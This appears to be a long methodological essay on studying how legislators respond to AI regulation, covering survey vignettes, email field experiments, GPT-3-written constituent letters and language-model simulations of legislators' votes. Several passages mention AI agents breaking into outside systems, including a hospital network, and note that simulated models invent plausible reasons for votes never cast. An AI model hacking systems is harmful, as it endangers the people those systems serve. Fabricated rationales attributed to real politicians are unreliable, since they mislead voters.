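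People were less willing to attack a democracy in all three kinds of vignette. A failed placebo test is therefore a reason to doubt an estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

A conjoint table of an AI bill states many of the bill's features explicitly. Aides who are told which agency is involved and what happens to state laws don't need to infer these from the sponsor's party, though they can still guess at anything the table omits. Adding rows helps only up to a point, because some combinations become hard to believe and long tables are tiring to read.

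The third remedy suits the sentence about a recent incident. All aides could read that an AI agent had found a flaw in a hospital's network. In one version the agent got in, and in the other it failed because the hospital happened to have repaired the flaw the night before. The agent is equally capable in both versions, so any difference in support for the bill comes from the harm and not from new beliefs about what AI can do.

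To make the sponsor's party random, the vignette could describe a Republican and a Democrat who wrote a bill together and tossed a coin to decide who would introduce it. But aides would then know that the bill was bipartisan, so the researcher would no longer be measuring their response to an ordinary Republican bill. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that embedding a natural experiment in a vignette can change the question in this way.

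Some studies don't need information equivalence. A campaigner who wants to know which senator should introduce a bill cares about aides' whole reaction, including what they assume when they hear the name. Information equivalence matters when a researcher wants to know whether aides would oppose the identical bill merely because it came from the other party.

### Guessing the researcher's aim

Respondents who work out what a researcher hopes to find may adjust their answers to help, which psychologists call a demand effect. Researchers often disguise their purpose to prevent this. Butler and Tavits, for example, showed politicians pictures of groups in which only some of the women wore hijabs, because they feared that showing all the women in hijabs would make the study's purpose too obvious.

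Demand effects, in which participants answer as they think the researchers want, may be less of a danger than they seem. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people in online samples. They told a random portion of participants what the experiment was about, in some cases stating the hypothesis, and on average this did not change the results. Even when they paid people to respond as the researchers expected, they found demand effects only in some of the experiments and none on average.

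Legislative aides differ from those participants because they care about the outcome. Few members of the public gain anything by confirming a political scientist's theory. But an aide who receives a questionnaire about AI disasters from a group that campaigns for regulation can predict the press release and answer in a way that strengthens or undermines it. Such an aide is trying to influence the debate and may have no wish to please the researcher. Mummolo and Peterson's results are less reassuring about attempts to influence the debate.

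Conjoint tables make the aim harder to guess, since any of several features could be the point of the study. They also let respondents attribute a sensitive choice to another feature. An aide who rejects a bill because it comes from the other party, for example, can cite the agency or state laws instead. List experiments conceal answers further because respondents report only how many items on a list they agree with.

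### Hypothetical choices and real votes

Aides' answers about an imaginary bill have no consequences. Researchers call the gap between such answers and real decisions hypothetical bias. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites theoretical reasons to expect a wider gap when a decision carries high personal risk or when people have little control over what they do. Both conditions apply to a legislator under pressure from party leaders.

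The best test of vignettes and conjoint tables comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums until 2003 on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, and then voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) recreated these decisions in 2014 with 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Each respondent judged ten imaginary applicants or pairs of applicants in one of five formats. The study then compared 21 effects of applicants' characteristics in the survey with the same effects in the real votes.

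| Format | Average miss (points) | Largest miss (points) | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in short texts | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | not applicable |
| One applicant in a short text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |

In the real referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Respondents who saw pairs of applicants in a table showed almost exactly the same penalty, despite the gap of more than ten years and the temptation to hide prejudice. When respondents read about one applicant at a time, the penalty was too small to distinguish from chance, although this format most resembled the leaflets.

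Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto suspect that attention explains the difference. Respondents who accept every applicant show no preferences, which pushes every estimated effect towards zero, and fewer respondents did this when they had two applicants to compare. People who saw pairs also spent about 60 percent more time on the task, without complaining more about its length. Researchers studying AI bills should therefore consider showing them in pairs, even though Congress votes on one bill at a time.

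The experiments were much worse at predicting overall support. The most accurate format implied that voters would reject 21 percent of the actual applicants, but they had rejected 37 percent. If a vignette experiment found 60 percent support for mandatory AI testing and a 14-point drop when the policy overrode state laws, the Swiss results would be a reason to trust the estimate of the drop more than the estimate of overall support.

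The choice of respondents mattered more than the format. The main sample came from the same population as the voters, but when the researchers ran the forced-choice version with students and staff at a university in Zurich, it missed one effect by 28 points and showed no penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. An experiment with aides who work on AI may also be a poor guide to aides who don't, and an even poorer one to the members they work for. The Swiss voters also decided in private, with all the relevant information on one leaflet, whereas a senator votes publicly and may know of a dozen side agreements.

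Experiments can also exaggerate the influence of news because they make everyone read it. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Information in the surveys changed people's attitudes, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people who were exposed to them. If reading about an AI incident would raise aides' support for testing by 20 points, but only a quarter of aides read about it, average support rises by 5 points.

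Aides who handle technology probably follow AI news much more closely than the public follows Medicare, which creates the opposite problem. By late 2026, many of them had read about AI agents breaking into outside systems. A sentence about another break-in might change few answers, even if the earlier break-ins had changed many minds, because aides who weren't shown the sentence would also know about the danger.

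## Field experiments that record what legislative offices do

In a survey experiment, an aide reads a description of an AI bill that they might have deleted unread as an email. In a field experiment, researchers send real messages to legislative offices, vary them at random and record whether someone clicks a link, answers a letter, attends a briefing or signs on to a bill. The offices usually don't know that anyone is comparing their behaviour, so they have little reason to try to look good to a researcher.

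Field experiments also avoid much of the nonresponse problem. When Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators on AI, about 98 percent of the offices they emailed supplied no data. In a field experiment, the researcher counts an office that ignores an email as a zero and includes it in the average.

Researchers assign the messages at random because information normally reaches legislators selectively. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, points out that party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know. If a committee chair briefed some senators on an AI bill and they later supported it, the briefing might have persuaded them, or the chair might have chosen senators who already leaned towards the bill.

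### Stories and fact sheets about AI

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested which messages about AI get state legislators' attention. In late 2021, they worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, offering information and an invitation to a December webinar for state legislators.

The emails had three kinds of content. The control version gave basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The expert version gave neutral facts about AI and linked to a fact sheet. The narrative version told a story about, for example, the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Each kind came with either an economic and geopolitical frame or an ethical and social one, which made six emails in all. Schiff and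 Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control email, and narratives raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff report that the ethical frame worked as well as the economic one in both parties.

Both gains are relative to the control group, so the number of offices they represent depends on how many control offices engaged. The table shows what the gains would mean at three hypothetical control rates.

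| Control | Expert information | Narrative | Extra offices per 1,000 narrative emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 10 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 34 |
| 30% | 38.4% | 40.2% | 102 |

A similar mailing suggests that the rows with low control rates are more realistic for clicks. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed state legislators in 2021 about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. Only 3.2 percent of the offices that received the first email clicked the link to a policy brief. At that rate, a 34 percent gain is about one extra office for every hundred emails. The AI study's control rate could have been higher, because it also counted webinar registration and attendance and had a different subject and sender.

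The gap between the 28 and 34 percent gains is too small to show that stories work better than facts. If each kind of content went to a third of the offices and the control rate was 10 percent, the gap would be 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Some of the extra clicks over the control email may reflect a more interesting link, because the control offices got a link to an organisation's website while the others got a link to a fact sheet or a story.

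Offices in legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Schiff and Schiff did not randomise these characteristics, so other differences between states may explain the pattern. The pattern fits the idea that offices most welcome a briefing on AI where few people have offered one. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, and offices are probably much more likely to ignore an invitation to learn about AI now.

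### What a click measures

A click shows that somebody paid attention, but not whether they support the policy. An aide who wants to regulate AI might open a story about a wrongful arrest to find material for a speech, while an aide who opposes regulation might open it to prepare a rebuttal, and both clicks would count as engagement. A story can also attract attention while reducing support. Purtle and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which stories about people affected by childcare policy raised support among Democratic state legislators and lowered it among Republicans. An advocate who picked the AI message with the most clicks could therefore win fewer votes than with another message.

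An office that opens an email may not act on it. In the child maltreatment study, offices opened 18.7 percent of the first emails, clicked the link in 3.2 percent and asked to consult the researcher in 0.3 percent (16 of 6,509). Emails with state data and a subject line that mentioned economic impact had an open rate of 22.8 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the control emails. Measured by opens alone, they would have seemed successful, but the click rates were 3.3 and 2.9 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

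Results also depend on who received the emails. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use. The recipients were state and federal policymakers whom the researchers had already identified as champions of the issue. A message that works on sponsors of AI bills may have no effect on legislators who have never thought about AI, some of whose votes a sponsor needs for a majority.

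Purtle and colleagues could not tell whether the legislator or an aide had opened an email. This matters a good deal for claims about what legislators find persuasive, since a busy legislator may never see the message, but it hardly matters to a group that wants a meeting with the office. Better-staffed legislatures may have engaged more with the AI emails partly because they have more aides to read them.

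Software can also make counts of opened emails and clicked links inaccurate. Researchers detect an opened email by placing an invisible one-pixel image in it, which the reader's mail program downloads. Some mail servers block these images and link tracking, so some readers are not counted. Some security programs open every link in an incoming email to check for malware, which can register as a click even if nobody has read the email.

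Missed clicks and false clicks distort the results differently. Suppose 3 percent of control offices and 4 percent of treated offices really click, a relative gain of 33 percent. If servers hide a fifth of the clicks in both groups, the rates fall to 2.4 and 3.2 percent, but the relative gain stays at 33 percent. If scanners instead click the link in a tenth of all offices, the rates rise to 12.7 and 13.6 percent, and the relative gain shrinks to 7 percent. Random assignment should spread both errors evenly across the groups, unless one version of the email has more links or sets off more filters. Researchers can discard clicks that arrive within seconds of delivery, or rely on outcomes that scanners cannot produce, such as attendance at a webinar.

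### Offices that compare notes

Legislators forward emails, share staff and talk to each other, so control offices can see the material being tested. Suppose a story about AI raises engagement from 10 to 14 percent, but a quarter of the control offices get the story from a colleague and respond as if they had received it directly. Engagement in the control group rises to 11 percent, and the measured effect is 3 points instead of 4.

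Purtle and colleagues dealt with this by giving every legislator in a state the same version. That made effects much harder to detect, because they were then comparing 50 states instead of thousands of separate offices. In the statistical models that allowed for differences between states, the effect on opened emails was no longer significant. They calculated that those models could reliably detect an increase in the odds of opening the email only if it was at least sixfold, which would mean a rise from 18.5 percent to about 59 percent of emails opened.

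Even separating states may not be enough to prevent support from spreading between legislators, since they also have allies in other states. *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation* describes a field experiment that tests whether support for a policy passes between connected legislators across state lines. It counts two legislators as connected if they signed the same environmental policy statements. Legislators who sign joint letters about AI would form a similar network.

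### Briefings and cosponsorship

Zelizer measured an outcome closer to a decision by working inside a state legislature, which he chose not to name. The Speaker helped him get access. Zelizer randomised staff briefings on bills about veterans and recorded which legislators signed on as cosponsors.

Cosponsoring a bill is a public position, so it reveals much more than a click. Zelizer found that information increased legislators' support for bills on average. He attributes this to reduced uncertainty, because a legislator who doesn't know what a bill would do has a reason not to cosponsor it. The effect was largest on bills that legislators were already ideologically inclined to support. If AI bills work the same way, a briefing on safety testing would mostly win over legislators who lean towards regulation but don't yet understand the proposal.

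In further experiments, Zelizer studied communication among legislators, which email experiments try to prevent. He found that cues from close peers determine a far greater share of legislators' positions than earlier research had suggested. Cues and briefings together increased support by more than the sum of their separate effects. In an experiment that measured roll-call votes as well as cosponsorship, group discussion seemed to make the coalitions behind bills less partisan.

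However, help for veterans is popular with both parties, and few companies lobby against it. An AI developer facing a licensing bill would send legislators its own briefings. Once they have heard from both sides, more information might not increase support for the bill on average.

Legislators also sometimes take official action without much thought. Zelizer recalls that in 1971 the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution honouring Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, after a member introduced it as a prank. A legislator may likewise cosponsor an AI bill without giving it much thought.

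### Letters by students and by GPT-3

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, used replies to test whether legislators would treat letters written by a language model as credible mail from constituents. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner gave these 12 letters as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and had it write 100 letters for each position on each issue. A program alternated between human and machine letters and sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators.

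Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the letters written by students and 15.4 percent of those written by GPT-3, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The gap of 1.9 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points, so it is probably real. In relative terms, it is an 11 percent drop in replies. The 34 percent gain from stories about AI is also relative. If only 3 percent of the control offices had engaged, it would be a gain of about 1 percentage point, which is smaller than the gap between students and GPT-3.

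Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's rate was slightly higher on education, though not significantly, and lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by up to about 4 percentage points. With about 5,400 emails per issue, each gap has a margin of error of around 2 points.

Kreps and Kriner took the similar reply rates as a sign that offices found the machine's letters almost as credible as the students', reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer a clearly robotic message. But the students' letters also came from invented constituents. Some legislators said afterwards that they had ignored writers who didn't identify themselves as local or whose names they didn't recognise, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. An office that applied this rule would discard both kinds of letter, which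 shrinks the gap in reply rates. The experiment therefore compares two styles of writing by fake constituents, and can't show how either would do against a letter from a real one.

Other legislators had noticed clues in the writing itself. One said that people in his less affluent district "write like they talk", while the AI-written letters were too formal. Another noticed that an email from a "Rebecca Johnson" described the sender as a single father.

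### Cheap mail and the next experiment

GPT-3 is now six years old, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. A language model can also make every letter different, avoiding the repetition that made older mass campaigns easy to catch. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, only 6 percent of the 21.7 million it received were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total.

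Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (June 2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. In written testimony to a House committee, Neblo (2025) said that congressional offices face rising volumes of messages and have few ways to understand what constituents are trying to tell them. He added that easy digital channels can make messages seem less authentic to staff.

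The reply rates from 2020 are therefore a poor guide to what a field experiment would get today. If offices trust email less, fewer will reply to any version, and small effects will be harder to detect. If they install filters, one wording may get more replies only because it passed the filter. Machine-written text also no longer implies a fake sender, since a constituent who cares about AI may ask a chatbot to write the letter.

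The offices that receive letters may also be using AI. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a congressional aide who has the chatbot Claude look up his old media contacts and run the office's communications budget. The aide believed staff were still not supposed to put constituent data into AI, but wasn't sure of all the rules. If offices let chatbots draft their answers to letters, replying will take almost no effort, so a reply will no longer be good evidence that anyone thought the letter important.

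When text is easy to produce, researchers can test many versions of a message. An experiment that compares one story about AI with one fact sheet may show only that the story was better written. With a hundred versions of each, the average result depends much less on the quality of any single text.

### Deception and officials' time

Daniel Linville, a Republican member of West Virginia's House of Delegates, objected to the Cornell experiment because he and his colleagues had spent time on people who didn't exist. Many state legislators have other jobs and share a few staff or have none. Linville also said he could not get the researchers to answer his questions. His complaints appear in Erickson's opinion column *There probably needs to be a law*, which wrongly describes all the letters as the work of AI.

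Legislators sent about 5,300 replies. If each took ten minutes, they spent nearly 900 hours in total, or between seven and eight minutes per legislator on average. Such a study takes the most time from the most conscientious legislators, because their offices answer their mail. Fake letters may also make officials more suspicious of real ones, which would hurt constituents.

One argument for the deception is that legislators who knew the letters were fake would read them differently, so the experiment would no longer measure how offices treat ordinary mail. Earlier researchers used invented names for a similar reason, to find out whether legislators answer Black, Hispanic or Muslim constituents less often, which few officials would admit in a survey. Answering mail is also part of a legislator's public role, and the public has an interest in knowing whether outsiders can manipulate it. Kreps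 and Kriner told all the legislators about the experiment and its purpose afterwards, which gave them a warning they could use.

This argument is strongest when the question is about deception itself. A researcher can learn which argument for AI testing interests an office without inventing a constituent. Schiff and Schiff's emails offered a real webinar in partnership with a real organisation, so an office that clicked could get what the email promised. Purtle wrote from his own university account and offered his own help. Such emails still take some of an office's time, and the recipients may not know that someone is tracking their clicks, but the researchers don't lie about who is writing.

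Researchers can also send fewer emails. With about 10,700 emails, a third of the number it sent, the Cornell experiment would still have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall gap of 2 points, though comparisons between the six issues would have been much weaker.

Asking for consent in advance makes it harder to get a good sample. Legislators could agree at the start of a session to receive a few unidentified test messages over the following year, and they would probably have stopped watching for them by the time one arrived. But those who agreed would be volunteers, which brings back the nonresponse problem. Permission from a legislature's leaders, which Zelizer had, lets researchers study many members at once, although a Speaker's approval is not the same as each member's consent.

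Researchers could also recruit real constituents who already want to write about AI and randomise which of two truthful letters each one sends. The legislator then hears from a voter who means what the letter says, and any time spent on a reply goes to someone who wants it. Recruiting would be slow, and the writers would be unusually interested in AI, as people who write to legislators about it generally are. In Congress, the small number of offices is a further obstacle. If the 535 offices were split into two equal groups and one letter had a reply rate of 10 percent, the other would need a rate of about 18 percent for the experiment to detect the difference reliably.

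## Substitutes for legislators: the public, former officials and language models

Congress has only 535 offices, and few of them take part in research, so many researchers study substitutes. They run experiments on ordinary citizens, recruit former officials, or have a language model answer as a senator might.

### Matching a level or an effect

Suppose 70 percent of the public and 45 percent of senators support mandatory testing of advanced AI, and adding a clause that overrides state AI laws would lower support by 10 percentage points in both groups. A researcher who tests the clause on the public as a substitute for senators will estimate its effect correctly but overestimate senators' support by 25 points. In the notation of the vignette experiment, the two groups have the same average Y(1) − Y(0) but a different average Y(0).

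An argument also has less room to raise support among people who mostly agree already. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of the public wanted guardrails for AI, so no argument could raise that figure by more than 9 points. The same argument might raise support in a sceptical Senate by 20 points. An experiment on the public would then fail to detect an argument that works on senators.

### Paired experiments on elites and the public

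The main evidence that the public can stand in for officials comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). Kertzer collected studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites and ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Of 162 pairs of treatment effects, 39 (24 percent) differed significantly in size between the two groups, and 19 (12 percent) still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

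Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, removed 23 treatments that they considered placebos, non-political or otherwise unsuitable, and combined similar treatments from the same study. After the correction, 23 percent of the remaining 90 comparisons differed. They concluded that Kertzer's result held up, but noted that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on the elites. If a message about AI affects neither senators nor voters, the two groups will look alike, but this won't show whether a message that works on voters would also work on senators.

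In the 30 cases where the elites responded, their response differed from the public's in 19, or 63 percent. That share is probably too high, because many of the elite samples were small, and significant effects in small samples tend to be exaggerated. Among the 28 cases where the public responded, the two groups differed in 43 percent.

Small samples can also hide real differences. If 100 legislators and 1,000 members of the public are each split into two equal groups, a researcher can reliably detect a difference between the legislators' and the public's effects only if it is at least about 29 points. A study could therefore find "no significant difference" even when the gap is large enough to matter a great deal to a bill's sponsor.

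Some newer evidence supports Kertzer. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram found all three similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. I expect substitution to work best for reactions like this, which need no special knowledge of how a legislature works.

### Why public polls do not show the Senate's level of support

Kertzer also compared the views of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public, surveyed in twelve waves between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the apparent gap between leaders and the public therefore came from those differences. Researchers could apply this by weighting a public sample to resemble Congress in age, sex, education and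 party.

Two groups' support for a set of proposals can be perfectly correlated even when one group supports every proposal less. Suppose 85, 70 and 55 percent of the public support a testing rule, a licensing rule and a ban on superintelligence, while 60, 45 and 30 percent of senators do. The correlation is 1, but all three proposals have majority support among the public and only the testing rule has it in the Senate. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between elites and the public among participants who had received no treatment. That makes public opinion good evidence of which proposals are more popular among elites, but much weaker evidence of whether a majority of elites supports any of them.

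Weighting also cannot reproduce a senator's circumstances. A 60-year-old lawyer who matches a senator's party and education does not have to please a majority leader or win a primary. Even legislators who want to follow their voters may misread them, as Broockman and Skovron found with state politicians. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that foreign policy elites overestimated how isolationist the public was. A senator who made a similar mistake about AI could oppose a rule, wrongly believing that voters disliked it.

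### Former members and aides

Former members of Congress are easier to reach than sitting ones, and they know from experience how a committee chair can block a bill. They may also speak more frankly, since they no longer face voters. This makes them useful for learning what politicians think in private, but less useful for predicting how sitting members will vote, because they aren't under the same pressures. Some have become lobbyists or advisers and face new pressures in those jobs.

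Former members also differ from the members who stayed. Some lost their seats because they were out of step with their party or district, and those who left before ChatGPT appeared never had to take a position on AI in its current form. A researcher could ask former members how the chamber works and which questionnaire wording would annoy a senator, but give less weight to their own support for licensing.

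Aides know the current politics of a bill, but if they give bad advice they risk their jobs rather than a seat in the legislature. Staff may also have filled in some of the politicians' questionnaires in Kertzer's comparison. Guntermann and Lenz checked the experiments conducted in person, where this is less likely. The effects on elites differed from those on the public in 19 percent of these experiments, slightly less often than in the full set, so staff answering for politicians probably doesn't explain why the two groups looked similar.

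### How a language model plays a legislator

A researcher can also give a language model a description of a legislator, instruct it to play that person and ask it to vote. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) did this for 432 members of the House in the Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023. Each description included the member's party, committees, education, birthplace, sponsored bills and 20 past votes, along with the district's income and population.

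For each new bill, the model estimated what the member would judge best, what the district would want and what party leaders would want, then combined the three into a vote for or against, or an abstention. Simulated leaders, including the Speaker, the two party leaders and the chair of the relevant committee, voted first. The other simulated members saw those votes before casting their own.

Li and colleagues then compared the answers with the roll calls. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, got 91.8 percent of votes right, compared with 86.5 percent for the best older method. The older methods had to learn from past votes, and tripling the number of those votes cut the model's lead to 0.4 percentage points (92.1 against 91.7 percent).

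Party alone predicts most votes, so accuracy above 90 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose ten senators cross party lines on an AI bill. A rule that assigns every senator the position of most of their party will be right 90 percent of the time but miss all ten senators the sponsor most needs to identify. Li and colleagues do not report how accurate this rule would be on their data. Their system beats it only if House members broke with their party on more than about 8 percent of the votes, and many members of such a partisan chamber do so less often.

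The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the position of each party's majority, which the simulation had to work out. A fairer rule would use only the positions that leaders had announced before the vote. Researchers could also report accuracy separately for members who voted against their party. Li and colleagues print only one prediction in full, a Republican's vote for a coin honouring the Marine Corps. The model gave the member's respect for the military, the district's veterans and the leadership's support as reasons, but it could have guessed the vote without them.

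Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 710 members' choices in 47 important votes from 2024. They gave the model each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. They also gave it speeches about the proposal by representatives of the groups, with names and parties removed. The best simulation had a weighted F1 score of 0.793. For each type of vote, this measure combines the share of the model's predictions that were correct with the share of actual votes it identified. Always predicting "for" would have been right about 77 percent of the time but would have scored 0.666, because it would have missed every opponent and abstainer.

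In *Simulating The U.S. Senate*, Baker and Azher (2024) had GPT-3.5 write short profiles of six members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and then play them in debates. The profiles were generic. Marco Rubio's policies, for example, were "aimed at advancing economic growth and strengthening America's role in the world", which could describe almost any senator's. A high school government teacher and a former congressional staffer rated how believable the debates were, but the paper gives no figure for the simulation's accuracy.

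| Simulation | Who was simulated | Result | Comparison reported | Party-line baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and Azher | 6 US senators | Believability of 6.4 to 8.1 out of 10 | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | 432 US House members | 91.8% accuracy | 86.5% for the best older method | Not reported |
| Kreutner and colleagues | 710 members of the European Parliament | Weighted F1 of 0.793 | 0.666 for always predicting "for" | Not reported |

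In Baker and Azher's simulation, language models playing senators agreed on a bipartisan aid package after being told that Russia was about to overrun Ukraine. Researchers could run the same test with news of an AI disaster, but language models may compromise more readily than senators do. When Kreutner and colleagues asked their best model to vote without a persona, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals.

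Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained models on choices that Brazilian citizens had made between policies from the two main presidential candidates. The models predicted people's other choices better than a party baseline, which assumed that each person always sides with the candidate of their own political camp. So a model can learn more about someone than their party, at least when that person has already answered many similar questions, which few senators have done about AI.

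### Votes the model may have read about

A model trained on reports of a roll-call vote can reproduce the result instead of predicting it. Li and colleagues used two models released in 2024, after many of the votes in their data. To test for this problem, they replaced legislators' names and bill numbers with random numbers, and accuracy fell only to 90.8 percent. When they swapped the names of members with opposing views, accuracy fell to 90.1 percent.

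These small drops suggest that the model relied mainly on the profiles. However, a member's birthplace, committees and number of children can identify them even without a name. The profiles also drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, which could describe events after some of the votes.

Kreutner and colleagues chose a model whose developer reported that its training data ended before the first vote, though they could not verify this. Simulating a future vote is safer. A model with older training data also won't know about recent events, such as the hacking by AI agents in 2026, so the researcher has to describe them in the prompt. The wording may affect the simulated vote.

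### Party stereotypes and missing dissenters

Kreutner and colleagues used a smaller model to test how much each part of the profile helped. The model scored 0.681 with only a name, 0.722 when the national party was added, and 0.728 with the rest of the profile. Members of the same party voted together slightly more often in the simulation than in reality, and the best model almost never predicted an abstention.

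It did worst on groups at the far left and far right. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite side, simulated members of these groups changed their votes much more than simulated centrists did. A model may be better at holding a position that is close to its own default. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) names two related problems in its title: too little variety in the simulated preferences, and political patterns that change with the prompt.

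A simulation that relies heavily on party is particularly risky for AI policy. It might easily place Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn among the opponents of new federal regulation, although one wrote the testing bill and the other cosponsored it. If it makes each party too uniform, most of its errors will be about the senators who decide whether a bill reaches 60 votes.

Simulating more people doesn't help, because a larger sample shrinks the margin of error but not the model's bias.

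### New issues and invented reasons

Past votes are weak evidence of legislators' views on a subject Congress has hardly voted on. Twenty roll calls on spending, veterans and immigration may show that a senator distrusts federal agencies, but not whether that distrust outweighs a fear of superintelligence. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025), which describes a commercial platform for simulated polls, claims results close to those of human polls only for "broad, non-time-sensitive questions". That excludes a question about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in late 2026, which is narrow and time-sensitive.

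Most AI bills also fail before any roll-call vote. *PoliticalSim* (2026) criticises Political Actor Agent for predicting votes without simulating the full legislative process. Adding committees and lobbyists would make a simulation more realistic but would require more assumptions about how they behave. A researcher could instead give the model everything a senator has said about AI, but the model would then be scoring the senator's public record. If asked for a bill's chance of passage, it would be forecasting.

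A model's explanations need even more caution than the votes it predicts. Kreutner and colleagues saw the model use details of a politician's real life to give plausible reasons for a vote the politician had not cast. A fluent account of why a senator opposes licensing is not evidence that the senator opposes it, and publishing the account could mislead voters.

### Simulated pilots

Simulated respondents are easier to justify as an aid to designing a study. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the demographic details of participants in six published conjoint studies and had the models complete the same choice tasks. The models often got the direction of an effect right but did poorly on its size, on differences between subgroups and on individual choices. The results depended heavily on the model.

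The typical error was often more than 5 percentage points, the median effect in such experiments. The models' training data may also have included the published results, so Hung and colleagues treat the overall agreement as an upper bound. They avoided the most advanced models because of their cost, and newer ones may do better.

Even so, they see value in running a simulated pilot before paying for human respondents. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, also recommends using synthetic data to test questionnaires. The case is especially strong for Congress, because the Senate has only about 100 legislative directors and a pilot with 30 of them would use up almost a third. A researcher could ask simulated aides to explain in their own words what a "kill switch" does. If some describe a government power and others a button in a data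 centre, the question needs rewriting, even if no real aide would have given either answer.

The guide also suggests simulating groups that are hard to recruit. This is less convincing for legislators, because there are few real answers to check the simulation against. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns against presenting synthetic responses as genuine public opinion, and a headline about what "senators" think would carry the same risk if the senators were simulated.

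Researchers also should not use a simulated pilot to decide how many people to recruit, because it may overstate the effect. If an override clause reduces support by 20 points in the simulation, an experiment with about 200 aides will seem large enough. If the real effect is 10 points, the experiment needs almost 800.

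## Structured expert elicitation of how Congress would act

Researchers who want to know whether Congress will pass an AI testing law can ask well-informed people, such as leadership aides, lobbyists, former members and practised forecasters, how likely it is to pass by a given date. The researchers don't have to find out what each senator thinks, because the experts have to weigh members' opinions, the legislative calendar and the leaders' plans themselves.

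Journalists often forecast what Congress will do in words rather than numbers. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the threats from AI appeared "unlikely to move Congress" before the midterm elections. One reader might take "unlikely" to mean 2 percent and another 30 percent. In structured expert elicitation, experts give numerical probabilities, and researchers decide in advance how to collect, check and combine them. No published study appears to have used a formal protocol like this to estimate how likely Congress is to pass a law on advanced AI, though a few are similar.

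### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, a method the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire privately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary without names, and the experts answer again. This continues until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. The experts usually don't meet, and anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the others by rank.

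*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 24 US experts on AI technology and policy. The experts thought the federal government unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years. Of the 11 kinds of measure they assessed, mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards were among the least promising. These are among the measures closest to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

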